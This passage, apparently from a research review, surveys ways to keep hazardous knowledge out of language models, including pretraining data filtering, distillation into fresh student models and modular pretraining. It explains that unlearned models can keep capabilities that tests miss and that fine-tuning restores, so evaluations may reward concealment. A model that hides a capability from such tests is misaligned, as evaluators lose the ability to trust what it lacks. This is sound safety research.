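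The neuron comparison requires the original model, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. Knowing the mechanism would probably help a developer build a better unlearning method more than another failed test would. The developer could then check, for example, for neurons that fire far more strongly on the forget texts than they did in the original model.

### Never learning it in the first place

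*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters hazardous texts out of the data before pretraining, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject from the beginning instead of recovering knowledge the model already has. Filtering needs no access to activations, but the developer has to decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of training, and can't use filtering on a model that already exists. A filtered model can also still read a hazardous document that a user puts in the prompt.

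Distillation lets a developer start from an existing model. After unlearning, the developer trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the first one's outputs. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes an experiment that shows why the student's starting weights matter. Two students were trained to give the same outputs as a teacher that lacked the capability. One began with random weights and the other with weights that already encoded the capability. The first then learned the capability slowly, at roughly the same rate as the teacher, while the second relearned it fast.

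The two students behaved alike until somebody fine-tuned them. They differed in what their weights still contained, so no test of their ordinary answers could have told them apart. The author concludes that robust unlearning after training may not be achievable, at least not efficiently, and suspects that no such method will work. On this view, a developer must either avoid teaching the model the knowledge or damage the model enough to destroy the structures that hold it, and damage alone may not be enough. Training a student from random weights avoids the old structures, but it gives up much of the saving that made unlearning more attractive than starting again.

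Another option is to keep the knowledge separate from the start. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes modular pretraining, a method from July 2026 that confines dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and beneficial applications, to particular modules of a language model. The developer can switch these modules on or off, so a vetted biologist could have access to a module that is off for everyone else. This makes localisation easier because the developer chooses where the knowledge goes instead of having to find it later. Shone and Dunlap also propose separating dangerous information during training, because they think a trained model may be unable to fully forget cybersecurity knowledge that was left off the list of things to erase.

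All of these approaches still require someone to decide which knowledge is hazardous. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that a model may combine seemingly harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose, and that removing those pieces could seriously harm beneficial uses. Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that really erased the dangerous knowledge might get a poor two-sided score on today's tests, because it would also erase related knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. Developers who choose the highest-scoring method may therefore be selecting for methods that hide knowledge well.
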